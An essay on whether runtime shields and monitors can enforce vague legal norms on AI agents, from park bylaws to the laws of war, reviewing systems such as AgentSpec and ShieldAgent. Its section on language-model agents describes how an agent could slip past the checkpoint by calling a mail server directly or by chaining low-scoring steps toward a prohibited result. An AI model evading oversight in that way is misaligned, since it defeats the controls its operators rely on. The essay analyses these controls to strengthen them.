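# Can open-textured legal norms be enforced by runtime shields on AI agents?

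## What open texture is, and what a runtime shield does

A runtime shield is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks or replaces the action if it breaks a formal specification, which is a statement in logic or arithmetic of what the agent may do. The agent may be a robot, or software that books travel or moves money for someone. To enforce a requirement like "stay below 6 km/h", the shield compares the robot's proposed speed with the limit before the motors turn. A legal shield would check actions against a law in the same way. But much of the law depends on terms such as "reasonable", "excessive" or "military objective", and nobody has managed to write down in advance everything those terms cover. One reason is what legal philosophers call open texture, the possibility that a case will arise that a term's meaning does not settle, even though the term's present uses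 are clear. Whether shields can enforce norms with such terms matters in practice to delivery companies, and the stakes are much higher for armed forces.

### A robot at the park gate

The standard example of open texture is a bylaw that reads "No vehicles in the park". The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced it in a Harvard lecture, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) thinks Hart almost certainly took it from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which concerned whether a stolen aeroplane counted as a stolen vehicle. The example can be extended to a delivery robot, a knee-high electric box on six wheels that carries groceries at walking pace and whose shortest route runs through the park.

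The bylaw is a norm, meaning a requirement, prohibition or permission that applies to conduct. Hildebrandt's *Legal Norm* defines a legal norm as one that attaches a specified legal effect to specified conditions. For example, anyone who takes a vehicle into the park might owe a fine. A shield works only on the conditions. It stops the robot at the gate rather than imposing a fine, and does so before anyone can argue that the conditions did not hold. For Hildebrandt, the meaning of a norm in a concrete case is "never given but always attributed", even when it seems evident, and people's ability to contest the attribution is part of the protection that law offers them. With a shield, much of this attribution happens when someone writes the specification, perhaps years before the robot reaches the gate.

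A rule is a norm whose content lawmakers settle before the conduct it governs, such as "No machine may exceed 6 km/h on the paths". A standard, such as "Operate machines in the park with due care", gets most of its content only when someone applies it to a particular event. The park bylaw looks like a rule, and it works as one when applied to a lorry.

Before a program can apply the bylaw, somebody has to formalize it, which means translating it into predicates and conditions. A predicate is a formal statement about a situation that is true or false. This bylaw needs only two, Vehicle(x) and InPark(x), and the prohibition becomes a rule that, for every x, Vehicle(x) and InPark(x) must not both be true. The logic is trivial, and the only difficulty is deciding whether Vehicle(robot) is true.

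### What a definition leaves open

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in 1945 as a feature of words in general. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) restate the idea precisely in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Waismann's first example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size or revives after death, which might be called a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. His second was a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but open texture requires only that they could. People define gold well enough to distinguish it from the other metals they know, which meets their needs but leaves the word undefined for cases nobody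 has thought of.

Many philosophers now exempt "gold" from open texture because they think science will find its true boundary (it is currently defined by atomic number). Shapiro and Roberts take no side on that, but they find open texture intuitively right for artefact words such as "car" and "chair", and "vehicle" surely belongs with those. They also note that open texture often becomes apparent when a background assumption fails. "Mother" was a clear word until technology allowed one woman to supply the ovum and another to carry the child. Something similar has happened to "vehicle". For most of the word's history, a thing that drove itself along a path had a person in or on it, and nobody had to ask whether the person was part of what made it a vehicle.

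Hart brought the idea into law. He argued in 1958 that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use rules to communicate, and that a penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core. An automobile is in the core of "vehicle", while bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes are in the penumbra because they share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot classify them. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case.

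He also described, as an error some judges make, almost exactly what a programmer would do. Take the standard case, pick out some of its features, and treat them as necessary and sufficient everywhere:

Vehicle(x) if and only if x is normally used on land, and x can carry a person, and x can propel itself.

Hart pointed out that this test counts an electrically propelled toy car as a vehicle but not a bicycle. It works no better for the robot, which travels on land and propels itself, so the result depends on whether it can carry a person. A model with a flimsy lid is not a vehicle, but the same model with a lid strong enough to sit on arguably is, although the danger and nuisance to people in the park hardly change. The test always produces an answer, but that answer depends on a feature nobody chose with robots in mind.

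In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons to doubt that a longer list of features could fix this. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and their aim is indeterminate until a new case forces them to complete it. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that peace in the park was worth the loss of cars and buses, but not whether it was worth the loss of a child's electric car, because that question had not come up. Freezing the definition anyway settles such questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Rules of interpretation do not help much, since they also contain general words that need interpreting. Hart thought every legal system compromises between rules that people can apply to themselves without asking an official and questions it leaves for an informed choice later. A flat rule against killing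 works well because so few circumstances outweigh the killing. A flat rule works less well for "due care", because even a precaution as easy as stopping to look and listen can be too great a delay when a man is bleeding to death in the back of the car.

*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) shows that Hart's open texture is more ordinary than Waismann's. Waismann had in mind events so strange that no one could have imagined them. Hart's legislators could have thought of roller skates but were thinking about cars. Bix imagines a draughtsman who spends hours listing everything that might enter a park. Only the cases still missing after that work would start to resemble Waismann's. Bix also argues that Hart never proved from the nature of language that judges must have discretion, meaning authority to choose among outcomes the norm does not settle. On Bix's reading,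 Hart gave policy reasons for leaving judges that choice. Ronald Dworkin later disputed Hart's view that judges have discretion in hard cases.

If Bix is right, nothing about language prevents a town from adopting the three-feature test and letting machines, including runtime shields, enforce it. Doing so would produce bad results, and the question is how many the town could tolerate.

### Fuller's truck

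The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked the core, the part of Hart's picture that looks safest for a machine. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the bylaw keeps the truck out without asking what the bylaw is for. Easy cases only seem not to need that question. A noisy car has to stay out whether the aim is quiet or the safety of people strolling, so nobody stops to ask which.

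Fuller's other example poses a harder problem for automation. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. At three in the morning, the police arrest a passenger who is waiting for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A sensor could establish with near certainty which of them was asleep, and a shield built on that predicate would act against the passenger and leave the other man alone. Fuller asks whether a judge who released the passenger and punished the other man would have betrayed the law, and he plainly thinks not.

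Schauer defends Hart's view that words carry meaning before anyone consults a purpose. The truck works as an example only because a truck is a vehicle, and there would be nothing to discuss if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies. But Schauer accepts that clear words can lead to a foolish result, and he separates two conditions that a shield's designers would need to keep apart. In linguistic open texture, it is unclear whether the word applies, as may be true of the robot. In legal open texture, the word clearly applies but the result still looks wrong. If the council had declared that delivery robots are vehicles, a robot rushing a defibrillator to a jogger who has collapsed by the pond would be a case of legal open texture.

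Replying to Fuller in 1961, Hart accepted that legal rules have exceptions nobody can list in advance, but said that a rule ending in "unless …" is still a rule. According to Schauer, Hart also conceded, in the preface to a 1983 collection of his own essays, that a legal system may draw the line between core and penumbra by a rule's purpose or its makers' intent instead of its language. His view still differed from Fuller's, because Hart thought a legal system may adopt recourse to purpose, while Fuller thought a system without it would not properly be law.

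Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, holds that a legal system can sensibly refuse to make exceptions to its rules. He argues that people should sometimes live with a rule's bad result, because the alternative is to let judges, officials or police officers rewrite rules whenever they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. He also denies that law must have any open texture beyond that of its language. His argument against exceptions is probably the best one available to someone who wants to build a legal shield, since few people would want a delivery robot to invent its own exceptions.

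The robot's designers could not settle whether it is allowed by appealing to the bylaw's purpose, because the bylaw's five words are consistent with more than one. A slow electric robot may be allowed if the bylaw exists to keep the park quiet, but perhaps not if it exists to keep toddlers from being knocked over.

### Four kinds of doubt

People often use "open texture" for any uncertainty about what a law requires. Schauer complains that a generation of law professors has used it as a synonym for vagueness, and he partly blames Hart's phrasing. The distinction matters in practice for a shield because each kind of uncertainty needs a different fix.

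- Vagueness is a blurred boundary on a scale everyone can see. If the bylaw closed the park to vehicles "after dark", dusk would be a problem. The council can cure it with a number, such as thirty minutes after sunset.
- Ambiguity is a choice between distinct meanings. "No bicycles or scooters with motors" may ban all bicycles or only motorized ones. Somebody has to find out which reading the council meant, or the council has to redraft.
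- Factual uncertainty concerns the world and leaves the words alone. The robot's satellite positioning is off by several metres, so the shield cannot tell which side of the gate it is on. A better sensor helps.
- Open texture is left when the facts are in and the words are as precise as anyone knew how to make them. Everyone can inspect the robot, and they still disagree about whether it is a vehicle. Somebody with authority has to decide, and the decision adds something to the norm.

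Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts suggest this is because people know where a vague word needs to be made more precise, but do not know where doubts about an open-textured word will come from. Waismann was less careful to distinguish open texture from factual uncertainty. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults him for failing to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. In his cat example, he asks together whether he can be certain that it is a cat and whether "cat" would still be the word for it.

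In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) uses a similar distinction to make a general claim about AI. Li argues that more data and better models help when the bottleneck is missing information, but that AI cannot help when people hold conflicting interpretations of the same information, and only human deliberation can. The first half of the claim is sound and explains why a better camera will never settle the status of the robot. The second half does not follow from the first, because a model might still propose a settlement that people would accept, even if data alone cannot settle the dispute. Li supports the claim with theory rather than trials.

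### The norms of war

The same problems arise, with far more at stake, in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions on the protection of war victims. Three of its norms, which also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, are the hardest test for a legal shield.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times" between the civilian population and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if, by its "nature, location, purpose or use", it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances ruling at the time. A bridge can therefore gain or lose that status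 within hours, even if the bridge itself has not changed.

Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, which would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This test is entirely a standard, because the Protocol sets no figure for "excessive" and no common unit for lives and military advantage. Commanders must forecast both the harm and the advantage from what they know before the attack.

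Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize incidental harm, and refrain from launching an attack that would breach proportionality. An attack already under way must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. Civilians must get effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. Much depends on what counts as "feasible", and the article expressly places the duties of verification and choice on the people who plan and decide.

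### The parts of a shield

Each time the agent proposes an action, such as entering a park or firing at a building, the shield gathers what information it can about the situation and uses it to assign true or false values to its predicates. It then evaluates the specification. In some designs, this includes computing ahead to check whether the action would leave the agent with no permitted move later. The shield then allows the action, blocks it, or substitutes another. Unlike a runtime monitor, which only watches and reports violations, a shield can intervene before the action takes effect. A legal shield also needs a way to hand over cases it cannot settle.

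1. The specification is the formal version of the norm. Does it prohibit what the norm prohibits, including in cases its writers never thought of?
2. The labelling function turns sensor data, records or text into values for the predicates. What evidence is enough to make "vehicle" or "civilian object" true, and how often will the label be wrong?
3. The decision applies the specification to those values and allows, blocks or replaces the action. If the norm calls for weighing one thing against another, who set the weights?
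4. Referral passes a doubtful case to a person or an institution. How does the shield detect that a case is doubtful, and can anyone with the authority to decide it do so before the moment for action has gone?

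## How a shield blocks actions, and which norms it can enforce

To keep the delivery robot out of the park, the shield has to work out in advance which lawful positions lead unavoidably to unlawful ones, and keep the robot out of both. A moving robot needs room to stop, so if the shield cuts the motors only when the next move would take the robot through the gate, it may be too late to stop it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute such a shield for agents that learn by trial and error. People supply a specification and a model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the shield from them. Bloem and others had already proposed shields for computer systems in general.

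### Where the robot has to brake

The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment". The park bylaw becomes:

G not (Vehicle and InPark)

The environment model is a coarse, finite-state description of what might happen after each action. It can leave out probabilities and most detail, but it must allow for everything that can actually happen.

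Suppose the model divides the pavement outside the gate into half-metre squares and time into seconds. The robot moves at 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per second, so its top speed is 5.4 km/h. Each second it can keep its speed or change it by one square per second, and it then moves at the new speed. A state consists of the robot's current speed and the number of free squares between it and the gate.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment, which the robot loses if it ever enters the park. It works backwards from the losing states. A robot at speed 2 with no free squares is still outside the park, but its state is lost because braking only lowers its speed to 1, which carries it through the gate. Speed 3 with no free squares or one is lost for the same reason. The next pass finds that speed 3 with two free squares is also lost, because braking leaves the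 robot at speed 2 with no free squares. A further pass finds no more lost states. Alshiekh and colleagues call the remaining states the winning region. From any of them, the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.

The shield allows only actions that keep the robot in the winning region. At full speed with six free squares, the robot may hold its speed, because it will then have three squares left, exactly the number it needs to stop. With five free squares, holding its speed would leave only two, so the shield makes it brake. The shield intervenes while the robot is still two and a half metres from the gate, before it has broken any law.

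Now suppose the environment also affects the robot's motion, and wet leaves can carry it one extra square in any second that it moves. The robot then needs five squares to stop from full speed, so the shield has to intervene four metres from the gate. The shield intervenes at that distance on dry days too, unless the model represents dry and wet pavement separately.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar case, a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and once opened it must stay open for at least three seconds. Their shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank would not overflow immediately. The game for this one tank has 602 states.

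A shield can come before the agent's choice and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the choice and replace the action only when it would leave the winning region. The second arrangement works with a finished agent that nobody can retrain, which is what most buyers of a robot would have. The replacement can be any safe action, but if the agent submits a ranked list, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. "Safe" here means only that the action satisfies the specification, so a replacement could comply with the park bylaw and still be dangerous, such as braking hard in front of a cyclist.

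### What the proof assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation of the specification, and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in the model. The proof reasonably assumes that the environment stays within the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts the result as a win for the shield. For example, if the model rules out ice, a robot could slide through the gate on ice without contradicting the theorem.

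The proof also takes the labelling function as given. It guarantees only that the sequence of labels and actions will satisfy the specification, so it still holds when the labels are wrong. If the council extends the park and nobody updates the robot's map, the shield will enforce the old boundary. If the installer set Vehicle(robot) to false, the shield will let the robot through the gate.

Probabilistic shields allow some risk of a violation. They block an action if the estimated probability of a violation is above a threshold. Some such allowance is necessary on a busy street, where a child could always run in front of the robot and a strict shield might never let it move. Researchers are still developing the method. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is about guarantees for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent whose actions have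 uncertain results. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about shields whose model of the environment is learned.

Setting a threshold is a legal question as well as a technical one. If the shield allows a 1-in-1,000 risk of entering the park on each delivery, a company that makes a million deliveries should expect about 1,000 entries. The bylaw does not give an acceptable rate, so someone would have to choose one.

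### The limits of watching and halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved that monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some specified bad thing never happens. The bad thing need not be dangerous, so "Send no invoices on Sundays" is a safety property.

Such a monitor observes only one run of the program, so the policy has to apply to each run by itself. The monitor cannot observe future steps, and the program might stop at any point, so it has to reject a run that is in violation now even if later steps would have corrected it. It also has to act after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable at some definite point. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages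 after reading a file, which the monitor enforces by halting the program when it tries to send. A monitor cannot enforce a guarantee that paying customers will eventually receive their service, because the service might still come however long a customer has waited, so there is never a definite point at which to intervene.

For the same reason, many runtime monitors use three verdicts: false if no continuation of the run could satisfy the specification, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. While the robot stays outside the park, the verdict on the bylaw is inconclusive, because the robot might drive in tomorrow. That verdict can become false but never true, while the verdict on "deliver the parcel eventually" can become true but never false. An inconclusive verdict means that the outcome depends on what happens later. A monitor with Vehicle(robot) set to true would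 still report "inconclusive", so doubt about whether the robot is a vehicle would need a separate signal, although a designer could refer both kinds of case to a person.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties, because it can halt a program but cannot stop time from passing. Schneider noticed this, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) works out the exact consequences by distinguishing events the monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. A policy that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can prevent the login that would violate it. A policy that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units is not enforceable, because it is violated when time runs out, which the monitor can only observe.

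A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. Such a monitor could hold back a customer's payment until the seller's program issues the service, then release both, so that nobody outside sees a payment without a service. Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some policies that are not safety properties. Holding back an action works only if the action can be delayed, which is usually true of a bank transfer but not of a robot rolling towards a gate.

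### Sorting legal norms

A shield is best suited to enforcing prohibitions of particular acts, such as the park bylaw and the ban on attacking civilians, because it can stop the act before it happens. Some duties can be restated as prohibitions. The duty to warn civilians before an attack becomes a ban on attacking without first warning them, although the exception for circumstances that do not permit a warning still needs its own predicate.

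To enforce a duty with a deadline, a shield must be able to take actions itself. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Halting the robot before it calls would guarantee a violation. A shield that can place the call itself can enforce the rule by intervening at the last moment when the call can still go through, just as it would intervene at the last square where the delivery robot can still brake.

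Deadlines can also conflict. If the care robot finds someone on the floor who does not agree to a call, another of Calinescu and colleagues' rules forbids it from making one for the next four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off just afterwards, the robot cannot obey both rules. Software can find such conflicts before anyone deploys the robot. But a shield could not avoid this one, because the robot controls neither the fall nor the fire, so people have to change the rules.

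Duties without deadlines are harder to enforce. If a finder has a duty to return lost property to its owner, no finite delay proves that the finder will never return it, so a monitor would never detect a violation. Courts often read such duties as requiring performance within a reasonable time, but "reasonable" is a standard, and a programmer would still have to turn it into a number of days.

Norms about purpose can treat identical actions differently. Two robots might follow the same route past the same houses, one to deliver groceries and the other to photograph windows for a burglar. Additional Protocol I, for example, prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A monitor that records only actions cannot apply this norm. Designers of software agents can also record an agent's instructions and written reasoning, but that reasoning is not always what produced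 the action.

Other norms require comparing an act with its alternatives. Under Article 57, an attack may be unlawful because the commander could have chosen a less harmful method, which cannot be determined from the attack alone. Schneider identified the same difficulty in computer security. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, so a monitor that observes only one run cannot block exactly the runs that leak. This limit is less strict for a shield with a model of its environment, because it can simulate alternatives. The shield would still need a list of feasible alternatives and a way to rank them by harm.

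The ban on disproportionate attacks looks easy to enforce by this test, because its form is G not (Attack and Excessive), which prohibits an act that the shield can stop. The difficulty is in the word "excessive", which the theorem does not address because it is about how a norm extends over time. In Schneider's formalism, every predicate must be a computable function that returns true or false for every possible input. An open-textured term does not meet that condition, since it may leave some inputs undecided. A programmer can always write a function that returns a value, as the three-feature test for vehicles does, but the theorem then applies to the programmer's term, which may not match the law's.

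In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) draws a similar division in a practical setting, rating requirements for a company's purchasing agent by how well a runtime check could enforce them. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" rates high, as does human approval for purchases above €5,000. A requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and contestable rates low, and Koch assigns it to design, audits and human review. The paper is a position paper without trials, but the ratings make sense. A computer can look up a vendor or compare two sums of money, but it has no comparable procedure for fairness.

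### Shields for language-model agents

A shield for an agent built on a language model naturally sits at the tool call, where the model's text turns into an action such as running a program or sending an email. Ronald Arkin had earlier proposed a comparable checkpoint for armed robots. The three systems described here check the proposed action, in some cases together with the actions before it. None of them computes a winning region, presumably because nobody has a finite model of how an office or the internet might change.

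*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. One example rule triggers on a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action or have the model reconsider.

In tests on household tasks, an agent controlling a robotic arm without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A single rule about pouring covered 96 risky cases. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as allowed to get wet, such as houseplants, so the robot cannot fill a bucket if buckets are not on the list.

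Wang and colleagues also gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Outside those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, as a user would, and approved 58 of them, about one in six, as harmless. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, which is negligible for agents that ran for 10 to 25 seconds. In eight driving scenarios that had led to violations or failed journeys, cars with the rules complied every time.

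These results are good for risks that somebody foresaw, since people wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests contained. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, including harmless pouring such as watering houseplants.

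*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from written policies, such as company handbooks or the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts rules from the text and translates them into temporal logic. When an agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action, uses language models and other tools to decide which predicates are true, and checks the rules. It can still allow an action that breaks a rule. Each rule has a weight learned from labelled examples, and ShieldAgent allows an action if its weighted score is close enough to the score for not acting. Chen and colleagues weight the rules because some extracted rules are wrong, and strictly enforcing all of them can produce many false alarms. Weighting changes a law substantially, because a prohibition becomes one consideration among several.

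ShieldAgent correctly classified 90% to 92% of about 3,000 recorded runs by web agents, many of them under attack. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. Checking a run took 31 to 34 seconds. The delivery robot covers four and a half metres in three seconds, so even a check ten times faster would be too slow.

Chen and colleagues also tested the system live, giving a web agent feedback at each step. The share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose from 68% to 81% on a maps site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software projects. About half the completed GitLab tasks therefore still broke a policy. Newer models are far stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the same design would probably label cases more accurately today.

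Some violations appear only in a sequence of actions. Reading a confidential database may be fine, and so may sending an email outside the company, but doing one after the other may leak data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a framework they call Policies on Paths, which scores each proposed action in light of everything the agent has done so far. Each policy returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of a violation, and the system combines them:

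v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The system lets the action pass, blocks it, or pauses to give the agent a hint or ask a person, depending on v. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so the system may block an action that no single policy would block. The formula treats the policies as independent, which exaggerates the risk when several of them respond to the same fact.

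Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so block rates, false blocks and delay are unknown. In the existing software, made by a company where two of them work, scores indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has calibrated them as probabilities, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 out of 100 such actions would be violations. Anyone using the software to enforce a legal norm would have to choose a cut-off on a scale with no fixed meaning. *SARC* (2026), a related framework, would add a queue for human review that takes account of how long an action remains reversible.

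All of these systems need the agent's actions to pass through the checkpoint. Schneider pointed out that a ban on sending messages works only if the predicate Send covers every way of sending one, including obscure ones. This is harder when the agent can write code, because it could write a script that contacts the mail server directly instead of calling the email tool. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting such agents or confining their code to an environment that the monitor controls. They also assume that agents do not plan around the checks, an assumption they call "fragile". An agent that remembered its own scores could learn to reach a prohibited result through a series of steps that each score low.

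## Translating a legal text into a formula

Whoever turns a legal text into a formula for a shield has to choose the predicates and add the exceptions. They also have to settle details that lawmakers seldom mention, such as units of measurement, how often to check, and what default the program should use when a fact is missing.

### A nationality law in Prolog

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of a 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. As a rule, this becomes roughly:

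Citizen(x) if BornInUK(x) and BornAfterCommencement(x) and Parent(y, x) and, at the time of x's birth, (Citizen(y) or Settled(y))

The formal rule has nearly the same structure as the legal sentence, so a lawyer can compare the two. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that has the same aim and whose programs follow the law clause by clause.

Each predicate then needs either a rule of its own or a fact from the user. "Parent" needs a rule because section 50 of the Act, as Parliament passed it, counted a man as the father only of his legitimate children. A programmer who relied on the everyday meaning would have written a program that granted citizenship to people the Act excluded. "Settled" also has a definition, which requires that a person is ordinarily resident in the country and that immigration law sets no limit on how long the person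 may stay. The time limit is a matter of record. The Act does not completely define "ordinarily resident", so the chain of rules stops there and the program has to ask the user.

The rules on naturalization contain both kinds of condition. Under the standard route in the 1981 Act, an applicant could spend no more than 450 days abroad in the five years before applying, which a program can count. The applicant also had to be of "good character". A program can either take the user's word for that or answer that the applicant qualifies if he is of good character. Even an applicant who met every condition had no right to a certificate, because the minister "may, if he thinks fit" grant one. A program can therefore work out whether an applicant is eligible, but not whether the minister will grant the certificate.

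Leaving such terms to the user was sensible in a program that gives advice, since a person can judge whether they apply. A shield instead uses a labelling function, which must return true or false for "good character" just as it does for a date of birth. Sergot and colleagues had also picked a favourable statute, since the Act was new when they started and courts had added almost nothing to it.

Tax software is the main commercial success of this approach. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes its success to inputs that are mostly numbers and already digitized, and to reasoning that is mostly arithmetic. Illegal results still occur, mainly because people manipulate how real events are assigned to accounting categories, and seldom because the calculation is wrong.

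### An ambulance in the park

The council's bylaw makes every vehicle in the park unlawful, so the council adds a rule that ambulances on an emergency call may enter. If the program encodes both rules in ordinary logic, it can derive both that an ambulance answering a call in the park is unlawful and that it is not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program becomes useless.

One repair is to put the exception into the original condition:

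Unlawful(x) if Vehicle(x) and InPark(x) and not EmergencyAmbulance(x)

This is consistent, but the programmer has to edit the rule whenever the council thinks of another exception. The program must also establish that a lorry is not an ambulance on a call before it can classify the lorry as prohibited.

Defeasible rules avoid both problems. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. The ban on vehicles stays as it was, a separate rule permits ambulances on a call, and the programmer declares that the permission outranks the ban. A further rule, such as one closing the park to everyone while a bomb squad is at work, could outrank the permission. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. With defeasible rules, a program can conclude that a white van in the park is unlawful, then withdraw that conclusion when it receives the fact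 that the van is an ambulance on a call.

The British Nationality Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog can represent this rule because it can treat a statement it fails to prove as false. The child counts as a citizen unless someone can prove that the parents did not qualify, so a later discovery could reverse the result.

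Parliament chose that default. The park bylaw has no equivalent, so the programmer has to supply one. If the ambulance's transponder is broken, the program cannot prove that the vehicle is on a call. The gate then stays shut if the default is "no emergency", while the opposite default lets in any driver who switches off a transponder. Lawyers would recognize this as a question about the burden of proof, but in a shield, a line of code that sets a variable's initial value may settle it.

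Defeasible logic handles listed exceptions well, but it can't handle the unlisted ones Hart had in mind when he ended a rule with "unless …", because a program can only compare the facts with the exceptions on its list.

### Finding the exceptions before the robot does

The SLEEC method, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers, is a procedure for getting such a list from people. Calinescu and colleagues bring together ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users. The group starts from a broad principle such as autonomy, chooses a proxy for it that the robot can act on, such as a person's assent, and connects the proxy to a capability, in this case speech recognition. The group then writes rules in a small language built around "when", "then" and "unless". One rule for the home-care robot reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes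 unless userOccupied then RemindLater".

A software tool then looks for pairs of rules that conflict or duplicate each other. The care robot's fall and smoke-alarm rules conflict, which the people in charge can resolve by shortening the ban on calling for help from four minutes to one. Another tool checks the whole set of rules against a list of things that must never happen and things the robot must still be able to do. It found a worse fault in the fall rule. The robot would never have called for help for an unconscious person, because that person could not assent to the call. The repaired rule applies the ban only when the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognizing whether anyone answers.

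When Calinescu and colleagues describe how the rule works at runtime, they say that the guardrail blocks the call unless the person assents, but they do not mention responsiveness. A programmer who followed that description would leave out the repair and reintroduce the fault that the checker had found.

The method is worth using because it finds faults that a meeting of experts could easily miss. But the checker tests only for the concerns that people give it. It cannot prove that assent is a good proxy for autonomy, which matters here because the robot's intended users have mild cognitive impairments, and a confused "no" would count the same as a considered one. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the people involved may fail to agree on the rules. In that case they want the developers to cancel the robot, and they consider that a good outcome.

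### One traffic rule and its hidden choices

Traffic law is well suited to translation into formulas because much of it concerns positions, speeds and signals. *LawBreaker* (2022) presents formal specifications of Chinese traffic laws and software that searches for simulated situations in which a self-driving system breaks them. Baidu's Apollo system broke 14 different laws, and 173 of the test cases also ended in accidents. A formula can evidently be useful for testing even if it captures the law imperfectly.

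Take a simplified rule about junctions: "Vehicles must not pass a red light, except to turn right without obstructing anyone." In linear temporal logic, it becomes:

G ((Red and BeforeLine) → X (BeforeLine or (TurningRight and not Obstructing)))

In words, whenever the light is red and the car is before the stop line, at the next moment the car must still be before the line or be turning right without obstructing anyone. The English sentence leaves all of the following choices open.

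| Part of the formula | What the programmer has to choose |
|---|---|
| BeforeLine | Whether a car has passed the line when its bumper, its front wheels or its whole body is over it |
| Red | Which moment counts if the light changes during the crossing. This formula uses the moment before, so a car that crosses just as the light turns red complies |
| X | How long a moment lasts. With one-second steps, a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres between checks |
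| TurningRight | Whether to rely on the indicator, the steering angle or the planned route |
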